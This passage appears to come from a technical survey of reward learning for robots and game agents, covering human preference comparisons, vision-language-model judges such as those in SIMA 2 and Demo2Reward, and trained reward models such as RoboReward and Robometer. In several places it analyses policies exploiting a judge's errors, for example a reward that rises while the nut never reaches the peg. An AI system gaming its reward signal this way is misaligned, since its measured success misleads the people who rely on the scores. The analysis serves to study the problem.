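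*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) had measured this habit. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing forbidden squares, and rated each step from −50 to 50. In the last episode, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. Its first step got an average rating of 9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the forbidden squares, −18.3 if it had already been taking the roundabout route, and −10.8 if it had been taking the shortest route. The ratings behaved like an advantage rather than a reward, since they depended on what the dog usually did.

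Ibarz and colleagues cite this work as an argument that people are bad at shaping rewards. MacGlashan and colleagues, however, blame the algorithm and consider such feedback a good way to teach. Their algorithm, which treats each rating as an advantage, learned five behaviours on a small wheeled robot.

The formula for comparing clips assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people judge by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example in which every step has a reward of −1 and both clips last two steps, so both add up to −2. The usual formula predicts an even split, but most people would prefer the clip with better decisions, such as one in which the agent heads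 for its goal. Regret fits real preferences better, so a model trained in the usual way may have learned something closer to an advantage than a reward.

One could change the formula or change the way people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried changing the way people answer in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Training participants to judge by summed reward or by regret worked well in the task they had practised, but in a new task they stopped following one of the two rules, possibly from fatigue. Rewording the question alone helped in some cases. The 2017 instructions were an early attempt to influence answers by telling contractors to judge only events they had seen in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there.

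### Comparing videos in 2025 and 2026

The Atari results are now mainly of historical interest. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that by 2020 a system with access to the score had succeeded in 57 Atari games. Comparing videos is still common, but much of it is now done to test robots rather than train them. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks, ran two unnamed policies one after the other on each task, and said which did better. A Bradley-Terry model, extended to account for task difficulty, used 612 of these comparisons to rank seven policies more accurately than a conventional test on fixed tasks. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) uses similar comparisons for simulated robots and also asks evaluators to explain their choices in writing, which made their answers more accurate.

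People comparing the same clips don't always agree. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators compared 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings, and all three chose the same video in about 80% of cases. Random guessing would produce such agreement 25% of the time. *SoliReward* (2025) uses comparisons to train reward models for video generators, and *WorldReward* (2026) uses them to test such models.

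Methods that train robots from comparisons are moving towards using fewer human labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a handful of labels and uses a pretrained video model to infer labels for other pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) gets its labels from a vision-language model. For its drawer-opening task, the researchers made the simulated robot transparent so that it could not block the view, which is impossible with a real arm. *Robometer* learns from comparisons between robot recordings on a much larger scale.

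In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used just 100 human comparisons to help train a humanoid robot on three tasks. A vision-language model proposed 12 different sequences of frame-by-frame rewards for each recording. The system kept one sequence per recording, chosen so that the reward totals agreed with as many of the human comparisons as possible, and trained a reward model on the chosen sequences. That model then scored the robot's own attempts. The system labeled short stretches of movement "positive" if they scored in the top 30% among those from similar situations and "negative" otherwise, then trained the policy on all of them, much as in the method of Amin and colleagues. After two rounds of 100 attempts per task, success rose from 93% to 100% for packing a box, from 70% to 98% for inserting a bottle into a carrier, and from 53% to 96% for passing a plate from hand to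 hand.

The human answers constrain these rewards only loosely. The 100 pairs came from about 200 recordings, so most recordings appeared in a single pair, and each pair had 144 possible combinations of sequences, only one of which had to agree with the person's answer. The success rates are better evidence that the rewards were useful, though they do not show how much the comparisons contributed and how much the vision-language model did. Chen and colleagues trained their reward model once and then froze it, as in the Atari experiment that failed. But their policy had much less opportunity to exploit the reward model, because it imitated labelled recordings for two rounds, while the Atari agents searched for reward over 50 million steps.

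## A general model as judge: SIMA 2

Comparing clips to train an agent on one Atari game could take a person several hours. A vision-language model can do this work instead. It receives an image or video and a sentence describing the goal, and a program turns its output into a reward, so the person only has to write the sentence. SIMA 2, an agent for 3D video games that Google DeepMind presented in 2025, doesn't need a person to write the goal either, because Gemini, the company's general-purpose model, sets the tasks the agent practises and scores its attempts.

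A vision-language model doesn't output rewards by itself, so researchers have to derive a score from it. They have compared its encodings of a picture and a sentence, prompted it to choose the better of two pictures, and measured the probability it assigns to the answer "True".

### Similarity between a picture and a sentence

CLIP, a model from 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text. Its training on captioned pictures gives each picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. If f(o) is the embedding of the agent's view and h(l) that of the sentence, the reward is their cosine similarity:

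r(o) = f(o) · h(l) / (‖f(o)‖ ‖h(l)‖).

The product is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The cross-domain perceptual reward functions of 2017 used a similar product but needed matched training pairs for each task.

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used this reward to train a simulated humanoid from sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". It learned five of eight poses, including the splits and the lotus position, with 100% success. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP can't tell crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible.

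The reward depended heavily on how the scene looked. With the simulator's original colours, the robot knelt in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle then raised it to 100%. Across four CLIP models, agreement with human labels improved with each increase in size, but the robot learned to kneel only with the largest.

A second sentence describing the neutral state, such as "a humanoid robot", can make the reward less noisy. The method then shrinks the part of the image's embedding that lies off the line between the two sentences' embeddings, since that part probably has little to do with the goal. Even so, *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes similarity rewards as often noisy and inconsistent, and very dependent on how the task is worded.

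### Asking which picture is better

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, put a vision-language model in the place of the Atari annotator. Their system draws random pairs of images from the agent's experience and asks the model to describe how well each one achieves the goal. A second prompt turns this description into a choice, and the system discards pairs for which the model sees no difference. A reward model r̂ then trains on the choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which is simpler here because each "clip" is a single image:

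P(o₁ ≻ o₀) = exp r̂(o₁) / [exp r̂(o₀) + exp r̂(o₁)].

Wang and colleagues also tried asking the vision-language model directly for a score from 0 to 1. In a drawer-opening task, the reward model trained on these scores output 0 throughout a successful attempt, probably because the vision-language model had given most images a 0. When it compares two images instead, the vision-language model can still prefer a slightly open drawer to a shut one, even if it would score both 0.

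The comparisons produced better policies than direct scores or CLIP similarity on all seven simulated tasks. On every task except cloth folding, they worked at least as well as comparisons based on the true reward. However, the conditions were favourable. The policies received exact positions instead of images, and for the three tasks with a robot arm, the researchers made the arm invisible in the images the judge compared. The judge was also less accurate when the two images showed similar progress, which is a problem because the reward should reflect small improvements.

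### How probable is "True"?

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) introduces *generative value learning* (GVL), in which a model sees the frames of a recording in random order and estimates what percentage of the task is complete in each. Shuffling the frames makes guessing harder, because if they were in their original order, the model could simply give rising numbers.

GVL works much better with large commercial models than with open ones. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that the open models understood the videos but were bad at writing numbers. Their method therefore doesn't ask for any. The prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the named task and asks whether this is true. The reward at time t is

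r_t = log p("True" | frames 1 to t, prompt),

where p is the probability the model assigns to "True" as its next word. Suppose this probability is 0.001 when the gripper starts to move, 0.05 when it holds the handle of the middle drawer and 0.6 when the drawer is open. The rewards are −6.9, −3.0 and −0.5.

The researchers convert each reward to a progress score between 0 and 1 by subtracting the lowest reward in the recording and dividing by the range, which gives 0, 0.61 and 1 in this example. These scores are available only after the attempt has ended. Judging whether the attempt succeeded requires the raw rewards, because the last frame would get a 1 even if the probability had risen only from 0.001 to 0.003.

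Using the probability of the whole instruction given the video worked less well. If the task is to peel an apple, the word "apple" becomes probable as soon as an apple is in view, even if no one has peeled it.

The table shows how well several methods put the frames of successful recordings in order. A value of 1 means the scores rise throughout the recording, and 0 means they are unrelated to time. The researchers used 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot recordings. They also used 497 recordings, covering 113 tasks, from their own benchmark, ManiRewardBench. The table includes Robometer, a reward model trained on robot recordings, for comparison.

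| Method | Model | Open X-Embodiment | ManiRewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | Molmo2-8B | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| GVL | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| GVL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | – |
| TOPReward | Molmo2-8B | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| TOPReward | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | – |
| Robometer | 4B, trained for the purpose | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The same open model that does poorly with GVL matches or beats a specially trained reward model when the score comes from its probabilities. However, a score that only tracked elapsed time would also get a perfect 1 on this test, because every recording shows a success and progress rises with time. Chen and colleagues therefore also paired successful videos with the wrong instructions. The average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, meaning the probability of "True" fell from about 19% to 0.6%, so the score depends on the task.

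They also tested whether the method could tell 150 successful attempts from 129 failed ones. They scored each attempt by combining the growth in the probability of "True" relative to "False" with the answer to a yes-or-no question about the whole video. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer and 73% for GVL.

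The method is sensitive to prompt formatting. Using the usual chat format cut Qwen3-VL-8B's ordering score from 0.95 to 0.50 on three of the datasets. Gemini can only be used through such a format, which may explain its weak result. Chen and colleagues used the reward to weight demonstrations for imitation learning, which improved results on all six real tasks. They didn't use reinforcement learning to train a policy on the reward, so these results don't show how much such a policy would exploit the reward's errors.

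### An agent that practises on tasks set by Gemini

In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team describes an agent that plays games as a person does, by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The team trained a small Gemini model further, mostly on recordings of people playing, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. The agent succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, in the games it had trained on. Judging and playing turned out to be very different skills, as Gemini Pro, the larger Gemini 2.5-era model that the team tested, completed only 7% of the tasks without the extra training.

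A user can give the agent its goal as text, a picture or both. The picture can come from a game's wiki or an image generator, or the user can draw on the current screen to mark a place, a path or an object. In one example, the user gave the agent a sketch of a tree and asked it to find such an object and interact with it appropriately. The agent found a tree and chopped it down. It also built a campfire from a diagram of the steps, with a larger Gemini model giving it instructions. These are individual examples, and the team gives no success rates for picture prompts.

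Gemini acts as judge when the agent has to improve in a new environment without human recordings. One Gemini model looks at the current situation and proposes a task that the agent can probably achieve. After the agent tries it, another Gemini model scores the attempt from 0 to 100, using the video and the instruction but no internal game data. Its rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of at least 50 counts as success.

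The SIMA Team adjusted the wording of this rubric until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of paired attempts. The paper doesn't report how often the two agreed. For its ordinary human evaluations, the team collected five ratings per video because raters sometimes disagreed.

The scored attempts become training data for the next version of the agent, which then produces new attempts. The paper describes this step only in general terms, so it is unclear how high-scoring and low-scoring attempts are weighted. The task setter also sees the evaluation results and can concentrate on weak skills. This focus helped in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had never trained on, where it struggled at first with an unfamiliar crafting menu.

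The team tested the procedure in ASKA and in Genie 3, a model that generates photorealistic environments a player can move around in.

| Test | Result after self-improvement | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| ASKA, fixed set of tasks | Successful tasks rose from under a quarter to all of them | Gemini judge |
| ASKA, game progress with a person giving instructions | Got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour | Milestones in the game |
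| Genie 3, city scenes used for practice | Scores rose on nearly all tasks, often by 25 points or more | Gemini judge |
| Genie 3, nature scenes not used for practice | Scores rose on most tasks | Gemini judge |

On the fixed tasks in ASKA, the agent's average score passed that of people with hours of experience in the game. But the same judge supplied the training signal and measured the result, so the score could also have risen because the agent learned to exploit the judge's errors. The human players had no chance to do this, because they never trained on the judge's scores. The shelter is better evidence that the agent acquired real skills, because the game only lets a player build one after gathering the materials and using the right menus. It can't confirm the size of the gains on the other tasks, though.

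Genie 3 offers no such check because it generates pictures without a list of objects or events that a program could consult. The improvement in unfamiliar nature scenes makes it less likely that the agent had merely learned peculiarities of the city scenes, but the same weakness in the judge could affect its judgments in both. Human ratings of the same videos would help show whether this happened. Rocamonde and colleagues had already recommended independent monitoring of agents trained on automated feedback.

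### A rising reward and no nuts on the peg

Such a measurement can be badly misleading. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, used without any adaptation. At every step it received the task description and the frames from the attempt so far, and answered 1 for success or 0 for failure. The reward from Qwen3-VL-8B rose during training, but the robot never put the nut on the peg.

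The judge's answers on three successful demonstrations help explain this. The researchers cut each demonstration off at every possible point, so the early clips ended before the nut was on the peg and the late ones ended with it in place. The judge accepted 5.3% of the unfinished clips but only 0.6% of the finished ones, so it was almost nine times as likely to reward an unfinished task as a finished one.

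The judge made different errors on other tasks. When the robot had to move a can, the judge recognised every success but also accepted 26% of the unfinished clips, often as soon as the robot had picked up the can. When the robot had to pull a box with a stick, the judge rejected every clip, so a policy could not exploit its verdicts or learn from them.

### Rewriting the judge's instructions

Gumbsch and colleagues left the judge itself unchanged and improved its instructions, with a method called Demo2Reward. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, a labelled demonstration, the judge's error rates and five clips that it got wrong. It then writes a new instruction. The system tests this on all the clips and keeps it if it raises

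share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted.

The small factor makes false rewards the main concern. Rejecting one more percentage point of the failures raises the score as much as going from recognising no successes to recognising all of them. The search can therefore get stuck on an instruction that makes the judge reject everything, which scores 1 out of a possible 1.01. For this reason, the search runs ten times, with 100 rounds each, and keeps the best instruction.

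For the nut, the original instruction repeated the task description. The new one describes the nut as a grey circular object and the peg as a red cylinder. It requires the nut to be fully seated with no visible gap and tells the judge to ignore partial placements. The table shows how the judge's answers changed on the demonstration clips.

| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after | Finished clips accepted, before → after |
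|---|---|---|
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Move a can | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

The judge still misses most successes on three of these tasks. Missing some successes to avoid false rewards is usually worthwhile, because a missed success slows learning but a false reward can send it in the wrong direction. When the judge used the new instructions and was consulted only at the end of each attempt, policies succeeded more often on four simulated tasks than with any of the other automatic judges, by up to 40%. Those judges included RoboReward, which was fine-tuned on robot data. For a real arm putting a lid on a pot, the new instruction worked about as well as a hand-written success test based on the gripper's position. After about 100 attempts, success was 20%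 higher than with the original instruction.

The zeros in the table are less reassuring than they look because the search used the same three demonstrations that produced these figures. All three were also successful, so the "failures" are only early parts of successful attempts. None shows a nut dropped beside the peg or an arm blocking the camera, which are the kinds of situation a policy may reach during training.

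The new instructions can also include accidental features of the demonstrations. Closing a box only requires putting the lid on, but two of the three instructions found for this task also required the box to be off the table. Another instruction described a blue stick as red, apparently because it looked red to the model. Such instructions can still give useful rewards, since policies trained with different instructions for the same task reached similar success rates. But a person reading them would struggle to predict what the judge will accept, which removes one advantage of stating a goal in words. The researchers warn that an instruction may stop working if the lighting or the camera changes after the demonstrations.

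### Done, or done well

These judges mostly assess whether the robot completed the task. A person watching would also notice how it did so, such as whether it pulled the drawer gently or yanked it. *Task Success is not Enough* (2024) investigates using video-language models as critics to catch undesirable behaviour like this, which an ordinary success test would miss.

A picture of the final state is often enough to judge whether an attempt succeeded, but not how it was carried out, because a yank may be visible only for a moment in the middle. Wang and colleagues' judge compares single images, which in the robot-arm tasks don't show the arm. Gumbsch and colleagues' judge gets five frames per attempt. In the 200-step can task, these are about 50 steps apart, so a collision can easily fall between them. Under the rewritten instruction for the nut, the judge must even ignore intermediate actions,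 which helps it recognise success but makes it worse at noticing a rough movement.

Judging how an agent completes a task also requires a different question. "Open the middle drawer" describes an outcome, but nobody can list everything the robot should avoid on the way. A critic has to work that out from its general knowledge, and its standard of acceptable behaviour may differ from the user's. Sometimes the manner doesn't matter. When Wang and colleagues' robot had to sweep a cube into a hole, the hand-written reward included a bonus for grasping the cube. The judge considered only the distance between cube and hole, and the policy trained on its choices did better than one trained on the hand-written reward, probably because grasping was unnecessary.

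SIMA 2's rubric partly covers how the agent completes a task, by asking whether it avoided unnecessary actions. But the rubric combines this with task completion in one score. If completion were worth 70 points and directness 30, an agent that wandered before finishing would still get 70 and pass. Trampling another player's crops on the way might not lower its score unless the judge regarded that as an unnecessary action. For some of its automatic tests, the SIMA Team wrote a separate rule that limits how many actions the agent may take after completing the task.

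A final picture can reveal poor execution that leaves a trace. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the robot has to move a glass of water without spilling any, and a half-empty glass at the destination shows that the robot was careless. The picture would not show a problem if the robot had swung the full glass past someone's face without spilling any water.

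## Reward models trained on robot recordings: RoboReward and Robometer

Researchers can train a vision-language model on large public collections of robot recordings instead of rewriting a judge's instructions as Demo2Reward does. But people made most of these recordings to show robots what to do, so nearly all of them show success. A model trained on them can reach a low error by ignoring the video and always answering that the task is complete.

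In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a model that watches a whole attempt and scores it from 1 to 5. Before they trained it, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was off by an average of 1.03 points on their test. Training it on successful recordings from Open X-Embodiment, together with successes and failures from RoboArena, raised the error to 1.45. The real failures did not prevent this increase, probably because they all came from one type of robot.

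### Making failures out of successes

RoboReward creates more failure examples without filming any. One method, relabelling, keeps the video and changes the instruction. A vision-language model describes the video in detail, and a language model then proposes instructions that the video would satisfy only partly or not at all. If the video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove, it gets a middling score for "place pepper in the shelf", since the robot did at least move the pepper, and a 1 for "clean the pot on the stove". GPT-5 mini checks each new example and rejects those whose score doesn't fit. The correct score for a video now depends on the instruction, so the reward model has to take the instruction into account.

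The other method, clipping, keeps the instruction and cuts the video short. If the pepper video stops while the gripper is still holding the pepper over the counter, the robot has made only a little progress toward the original goal.

The middle column below summarises the scoring rubric, and the examples are invented.

| Score | Meaning | "Put the pepper in the pot" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change that matters for the goal | The robot moved a spoon |
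| 2 | A small, insufficient change | The gripper holds the pepper over the counter |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet | The pepper lies beside the pot |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet | The pepper is in the pot, but the gripper hasn't let go |
| 5 | All requirements met | The pepper is in the pot and the gripper is clear |

The researchers chose five levels after an experiment in simulation. Robots trained with a learned success-or-failure reward improved much more slowly than robots trained with a learned progress score. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous score, and people find them easier to assign consistently.

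Lee and colleagues trained two models on 45,072 scored examples and compared them with 20 others on 2,831 test examples that a person had checked. The table shows the average error in points for some of the models.

| Model | All robot datasets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untrained for this task | 0.89 | 0.85 |
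| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

GPT-5 mini probably had an advantage, because it had already filtered out examples whose labels it disagreed with. The benefit of the manufactured failures is also less certain than the first column suggests, because outside RoboArena every failure in the test came from relabelling or clipping, as in the training data. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, the 4B model did no better with the manufactured examples (an error of 0.81) than without them (0.80). The test therefore shows that manufactured examples help a model recognise manufactured failures on many robots, but not how much they help with real failures on a robot new to the model.

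### Errors that reach the robot

The researchers then used the scores to train a real WidowX arm on two tasks. The algorithm, DSRL, keeps a pretrained policy fixed and learns which random noise to feed into it, so the robot can make only movements the policy can already produce. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
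| None (the original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data and designed partly to estimate progress. Lee and colleagues examined three of its mistakes. In one attempt, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave a score of 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave it a 2. In the third, the gripper was still holding a monkey above the towel at the end, and the model gave a 5.

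They also asked the model to describe these videos. It identified the objects correctly, including a can of green beans in the background. But it described the fingers in the first video closing around the handle and pulling, which the video doesn't clearly show. Its description of the second ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. The researchers suggest that the model fills gaps in what it sees with what usually happens in such a task. A reward that depends on a slight movement of the drawer is especially vulnerable to such errors.

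### Robometer: learning from failures without progress labels

Clipped or relabelled recordings of successes still show a robot moving competently, without the fumbled grasps and dropped objects that are common when a robot is learning. *Robometer* therefore trains on real failures as well. Its dataset, RBM-1M, has more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people and simulated attempts.

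Robometer is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model with three added outputs, and its training loss is the sum of their three losses.

- The progress output estimates how much of the task is complete at each frame. For a successful recording, the target is the frame's position in time, so eight evenly spaced frames get 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1.
- The success output gives the probability that the task is complete. Its target is 1 for the last frame of a successful recording and 0 for earlier ones.
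- The preference output sees two recordings and one instruction, and predicts which recording fulfils the instruction better. It is separate from the progress output, whereas the Atari reward model derived each preference from summed rewards.

The third output lets the model learn from failed attempts. Suppose a robot carries a marker to a pen holder and drops it just beside the holder. Its progress at the end could be 0.8, because the marker is close, or nearly 0, because the robot has to start again. Someone would have to make similar judgments for every frame of every failure. But a recording in which the marker ends up in the holder is clearly better, and a program can label that pair automatically if each attempt is marked as a success or failure. The failed recording gets no progress targets, but it can still improve the progress estimates, because all three outputs use the same underlying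 network, which has to learn to tell a drop from a placement.

Two other kinds of comparison need no failed recordings. In the first, the two recordings show different tasks and the instruction fits only one of them, so the other gets a progress target of 0 throughout. The second plays part of a successful recording backwards, a technique from *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which is a method for learning new task variations from an instruction without new demonstrations. For example, a video of a drawer opening might run forward to 60% and then back to 20%, so the drawer appears to close again and the progress targets fall. Robometer pairs the forward version with the rewound one and treats the forward version as better.

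The researchers tested how much each ingredient contributed, using recordings from scenes that were absent from the training data.

| Training | Frame order within successes | Ranking of attempts | Final score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

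The ranking measure is 1 if the final scores order every pair of attempts at a task correctly, and 0 if correct and incorrect orderings are equally common. This measure doubled, while the measure of frame order hardly changed. A test that uses only successful recordings would not have shown the improvement.

On the same ranking test, RoboReward 4B scored 0.50 and RoboReward 8B scored 0.47. GVL and TOPReward, which prompt a general model, scored 0.19 and 0.13. Robometer still reached 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data, so its lead comes partly from its method and partly from its larger dataset. RoboReward is also at a disadvantage on this test because its five-point scale can produce ties, which earn no credit.

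*Robometer* also compares the two reward models on a real Franka arm, again using DSRL. After 10,000 steps, or up to 45 minutes, success on a single-stage task had risen from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward 4B. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

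Robometer's scores were useful without further practice too. Policies trained on a fixed mixture of good and poor demonstrations succeeded on average 2.4 times as often with Robometer's rewards as with those of the best alternative. The researchers also used drops and plateaus in the scores to identify which of 100 recordings were failures (70 were). Robometer's average F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most failures and raises few false alarms, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward 4B and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini.

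### When later does not mean further

Using time as a stand-in for progress gives every frame of a successful recording a label without manual labeling. This assumes that later frames are closer to completion and that the task advances at a steady rate.

In one invented recording of a drawer being opened, the gripper reaches the handle after 2 of 8 seconds, so that frame gets the label 0.25. In another, the robot pauses first and reaches the handle after 12 of 16 seconds, so almost the same picture gets 0.75. If both kinds of recording are equally common, a model given only the picture learns to predict about 0.5, which matches neither label. The label also rises during the pause, although nothing changes. It rises even when the gripper slips off the handle and has to try again, or when the robot accidentally pushes the drawer shut before finally opening it.

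Rewound videos teach a model that progress can decrease, but they imitate real mistakes poorly. A video of a robot lifting a cup, played backwards, shows the robot setting the cup down neatly, whereas a dropped cup falls and may roll away.

In *Yuheng*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that exposes these problems. It has 1,101 recordings of 90 tasks, and about 60% of the recordings are unsuccessful, some because they stop midway. Models had to put pairs of frames from the same recording in order, or recognise that the two frames showed about equal progress. They also had to place the final frame in the lower, middle or upper third of the progress scale.

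| Model | Frame pairs, successful | Frame pairs, unsuccessful | Final third correct | Average progress error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 80% | 63% | 55% | 23 points |
| RoboReward 8B | 73% | 59% | 57% | 19 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82% | 67% | 81% | 12 points |
| Yuheng 27B | 81% | 69% | 79% | 10 points |

Yuheng receives several frames from one demonstration, each with a progress value, and places the current frame on that scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the same reference frames, but Robometer and RoboReward got only the instruction, so the table does not isolate the effect of time-based labels. A more direct test kept Yuheng's architecture but replaced its labels, which describe what the robot has accomplished, with positions in time. This roughly doubled the error.

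### The same pick, three times

Better labels don't help if the image doesn't show how much of the task is done. Suppose a robot has to take three screws from a full box and drop them through a slot. The camera image looks nearly the same each time the gripper reaches into the box, but the task is 0, 1/3 or 2/3 complete. Yuheng scores each frame separately, so it would have to give all three nearly the same value. Zhang and colleagues use repeated picking in their survey to argue that progress models need an explicit memory of which parts of the task are finished, pending or undone.

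Robometer receives only eight frames spread over the attempt so far. Four minutes into an attempt, those frames are about 34 seconds apart, and the robot can complete a whole pick between two of them. The Robometer paper acknowledges this limitation for very long tasks.

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu et al., 2026) puts the memory inside the network. Its model, REMORA, stores a small summary of what each camera has recorded and updates it with every new frame. If the evidence fits two progress values, such as 0.2 and 0.7, REMORA chooses the one closer to its previous estimate instead of averaging them, because the average of 0.45 may not match any actual stage of the task.

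REMORA's dataset has 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, with about a tenth kept for testing. In 263 of the recordings, the robot makes a real mistake and recovers. People marked the frames where things went wrong, and the progress targets fall during those frames. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contained mistakes, REMORA's average error was 3.3 percentage points when it chose between the peaks of its predicted distribution and 6.0 when it used the median. SARM, which relies on labelled task stages, had an error of 3.5 points and ordered the frames slightly better, so REMORA's advantage on this task is small. Every recording ends in success, so the results don't show how the model would score a failure that the robot never corrects.

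### Subtasks and steps

In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) start from a list of subtasks that the user supplies in order. The model picks the subtask the robot is working on and estimates the progress p within it. If k of K subtasks come before it, the overall progress is

P = (k + p)/K.

One of their tasks is to assemble a model airplane in nine parts. When six parts are done and the robot is halfway through inserting a screw, P is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If the screw falls, p returns to 0 and P drops only to 6/9, or 0.67, so the robot keeps credit for the wing it attached earlier. The formula can't represent a state in which a later part is finished but an earlier one has come loose.

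To make training labels, annotators mark where each subtask ends and where the robot struggled or lost ground, and a program turns these marks into a progress curve. Marking took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 for assigning numbers directly. Training on these labels also improved Robometer. On a toy-car assembly task, its scores fell and recovered around a marked failure 85% of the time, up from 49% with its original kind of target. Much of the problem was therefore in the labels rather than the model.

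After training on 15 labelled recordings of the airplane task, Grana had a typical error of 0.31 subtasks, compared with 0.49 for Robometer with the same recordings. Supplying the list of subtasks also helped GPT-6 Astra, reducing its error on the car task from 1.58 subtasks to 0.52. But GPT-6 Astra took 42 seconds per query, while Grana took 0.16 seconds.

Cao and colleagues then used Grana to give more weight to useful moments in imitation learning. In the first round, the weighted policy succeeded in 58% of trials on each of the two assembly tasks, compared with 42% without weighting. In the second round, it succeeded in 75% of trials on the airplane and 67% on the car, compared with 50% and 42% without weighting. Each figure comes from only 12 trials, so any single gap could be due to chance, but the weighted policy did better in all four comparisons.

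*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate reward program for each step of a task instead of a progress score from a vision-language model. A large language model divides the task into steps and writes the programs. A counter records the current step, and only that step's program is active. At certain moments, a smaller vision-language model judges from the images whether the step is complete. If it judges the step complete, the counter advances and the next program becomes active. In a task with three identical picks, the counter records which pick the robot is on, which the image alone doesn't show.

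On 75 simulated tasks, policies trained from scratch succeeded 49% of the time with RoboStep, 8% with RoboReward and 4% with Robometer. This comparison is unfair to the judges because RoboStep's reward programs could read exact positions from the simulator. A better-controlled experiment used the same reward programs in two conditions. In both, simulator rules advanced the step counter and the policy was told which step it was on. Success averaged 68% when one program was active at a time and 43% when all were active at once.

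The counter also makes the system sensitive to false acceptances, where the check accepts an unfinished step. In a test with artificial errors, success was 94% with a perfect check. It fell to 66% when the check rejected 30% of completed steps, and to 22% when it accepted 30% of unfinished ones. After a false rejection, the system can check again later. A false acceptance moves the counter on, so the robot starts earning rewards for the next step before it has finished the current one. Checking more often can make this worse. On the Meta-World tasks, policies succeeded 31% of the time when the system checked every 128 steps, but only 13% when it checked every 16, probably because each extra check was another chance to accept an unfinished step.

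## Copying only the parts that make progress: folding T-shirts with SARM

In Grana's assembly experiments, a progress score determined how strongly a policy imitated each moment of a recording. Several systems take their weighting rule from *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a project on folding T-shirts. Its dataset was 200 hours of recordings, of varying quality, in which people steered two robot arms through the task. A policy that copied everything almost never folded a shirt, while one that gave more weight to moments of progress usually did.

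Selective imitation can require choosing which recorded actions to copy, whom to copy, or which states in a demonstration to aim for.

### Whom to copy

*Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023) tested whether people prefer to copy those who want the same things. Its 150 participants moved around a small on-screen grid and scored points by collecting a coloured gem. Each participant had one of two sets of gem values. Before each level, they watched simulated agents take the best route under one set or the other, so they could work out which agent shared their values.

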